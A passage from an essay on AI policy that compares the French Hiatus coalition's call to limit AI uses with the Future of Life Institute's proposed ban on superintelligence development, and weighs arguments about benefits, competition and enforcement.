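Two later texts show how widely demands about AI can differ, though nothing indicates that David signed or inspired either. Hiatus, a coalition of French civil society organisations, launched its manifesto ahead of the AI summit that France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French version is Hiatus' *L’IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), or "AI against human, social and environmental rights". In the English version, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist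 AI and its World* (2025), the coalition demands democratic control and "a drastic limitation" of AI's uses, but doesn't list which uses should end. It blames AI for deskilling workers, reinforcing discrimination and consuming raw materials, water and energy. It accepts that certain applications might serve the general interest, and admits that nobody yet has any hindsight about handing crucial functions in healthcare and education over to AI.

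On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably (DDG, 2025, *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute (October 2025)*). The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The proposed ban would have no fixed end, whereas in March 2023 the institute had asked only for a six-month pause in training advanced systems.

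A government could meet either demand in full without acting on the other. The institute's ban would not affect a bank's scoring program or the geolocation, automatic replies and shopping suggestions that open the presentation of David and Sauviat's book. Hiatus's limits could remove such tools from many workplaces while a laboratory kept trying to build a superintelligence. The book's subject matter is much closer to that of Hiatus. The 2016 testimony expressed the same fear as the institute but went further than the institute does now, since it would have stopped all AI research, not only the most ambitious part.

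Carbonell prefers to begin with workers rather than with a law. He ends his book by calling for a "Luddite renewal", named after the English workers who broke machines two centuries ago, in which workers would organise to regain control over production and innovation. Jarrige gives an example from Dutch universities, where a group of academics has called in an open letter for an end to the blind adoption of AI. Such refusals can be precise, because the people who make them know which tools damage their work, but they are little help to people who have not been hired.

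### Benefits, rivals and enforcement

The most obvious objection is that restricting AI sacrifices benefits. If Barrot is right that AI finds cancers early, a ban on all AI research would have led to avoidable deaths, and there is no good defence of the association's 2016 position on this point. Limits on particular uses can avoid this loss, because a country can allow AI for reading scans and forbid it for sentencing. The institute's ban can also spare medical tools that do not require a superintelligence, but it would give up whatever a safe superintelligence might have discovered.

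Some of the harms can also be remedied without restricting AI. Irwin and Brown report a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would give people whom offices no longer hire work that depends on human relations. It would not help translators who now correct a machine's drafts. Supporters of restriction should therefore concentrate on the harms that money cannot repair, such as the loss of control over one's work.

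Governments more often appeal to competition. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports that President Macron called at the summit for a strategy to help Europe catch up on AI investment, while unions and other critics held a counter-summit. France had already put €1.5 billion into its national strategy, Barrot told the Assemblée nationale. In the text from La Quadrature du Net, Hiatus replies that Europe will probably never catch up, and that the race is harmful anyway because it concentrates power and speeds up ecological damage.

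The first half of that reply is weak. Even if France cannot win the race, it may still lose by dropping out, because without AI companies of its own it would buy more from the American ones that David and Sauviat accuse of taking the profits. The association had seen part of this problem in 2016, which is why it planned to campaign abroad as well. But the objection has much less force against limits on use than against a ban on research. Researchers could leave if France alone banned their work, whereas no rival country would gain an export market if France forbade its courts to use risk scores.

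Enforcement also depends on what the law forbids. The institute's statement does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met. DDG, a law firm, thinks such a ban would need an independent scientific body, a democratic procedure for public approval, and a system for monitoring the computing power behind the most powerful models. Large computing centres are easier to find than most banned items, but a single country that refused inspection could defeat the ban. DDG cites existing restraints on nuclear research, biotechnology and chemical weapons. But by DDG's own description, these restraints allow the science to continue and control how it is applied, so they are a better precedent for limiting AI's use than for banning its development.

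A government can limit the use of AI without foreign agreement, but it must then check thousands of offices, where a manager can consult a chatbot on a private phone. These limits work best where someone knows enough to complain and has a reason to. A defendant's lawyer can ask how the judge reached a sentence, and a union can ask how an employer sets targets. Young applicants rejected by a program are less likely to complain, because they usually don't know that one was used.
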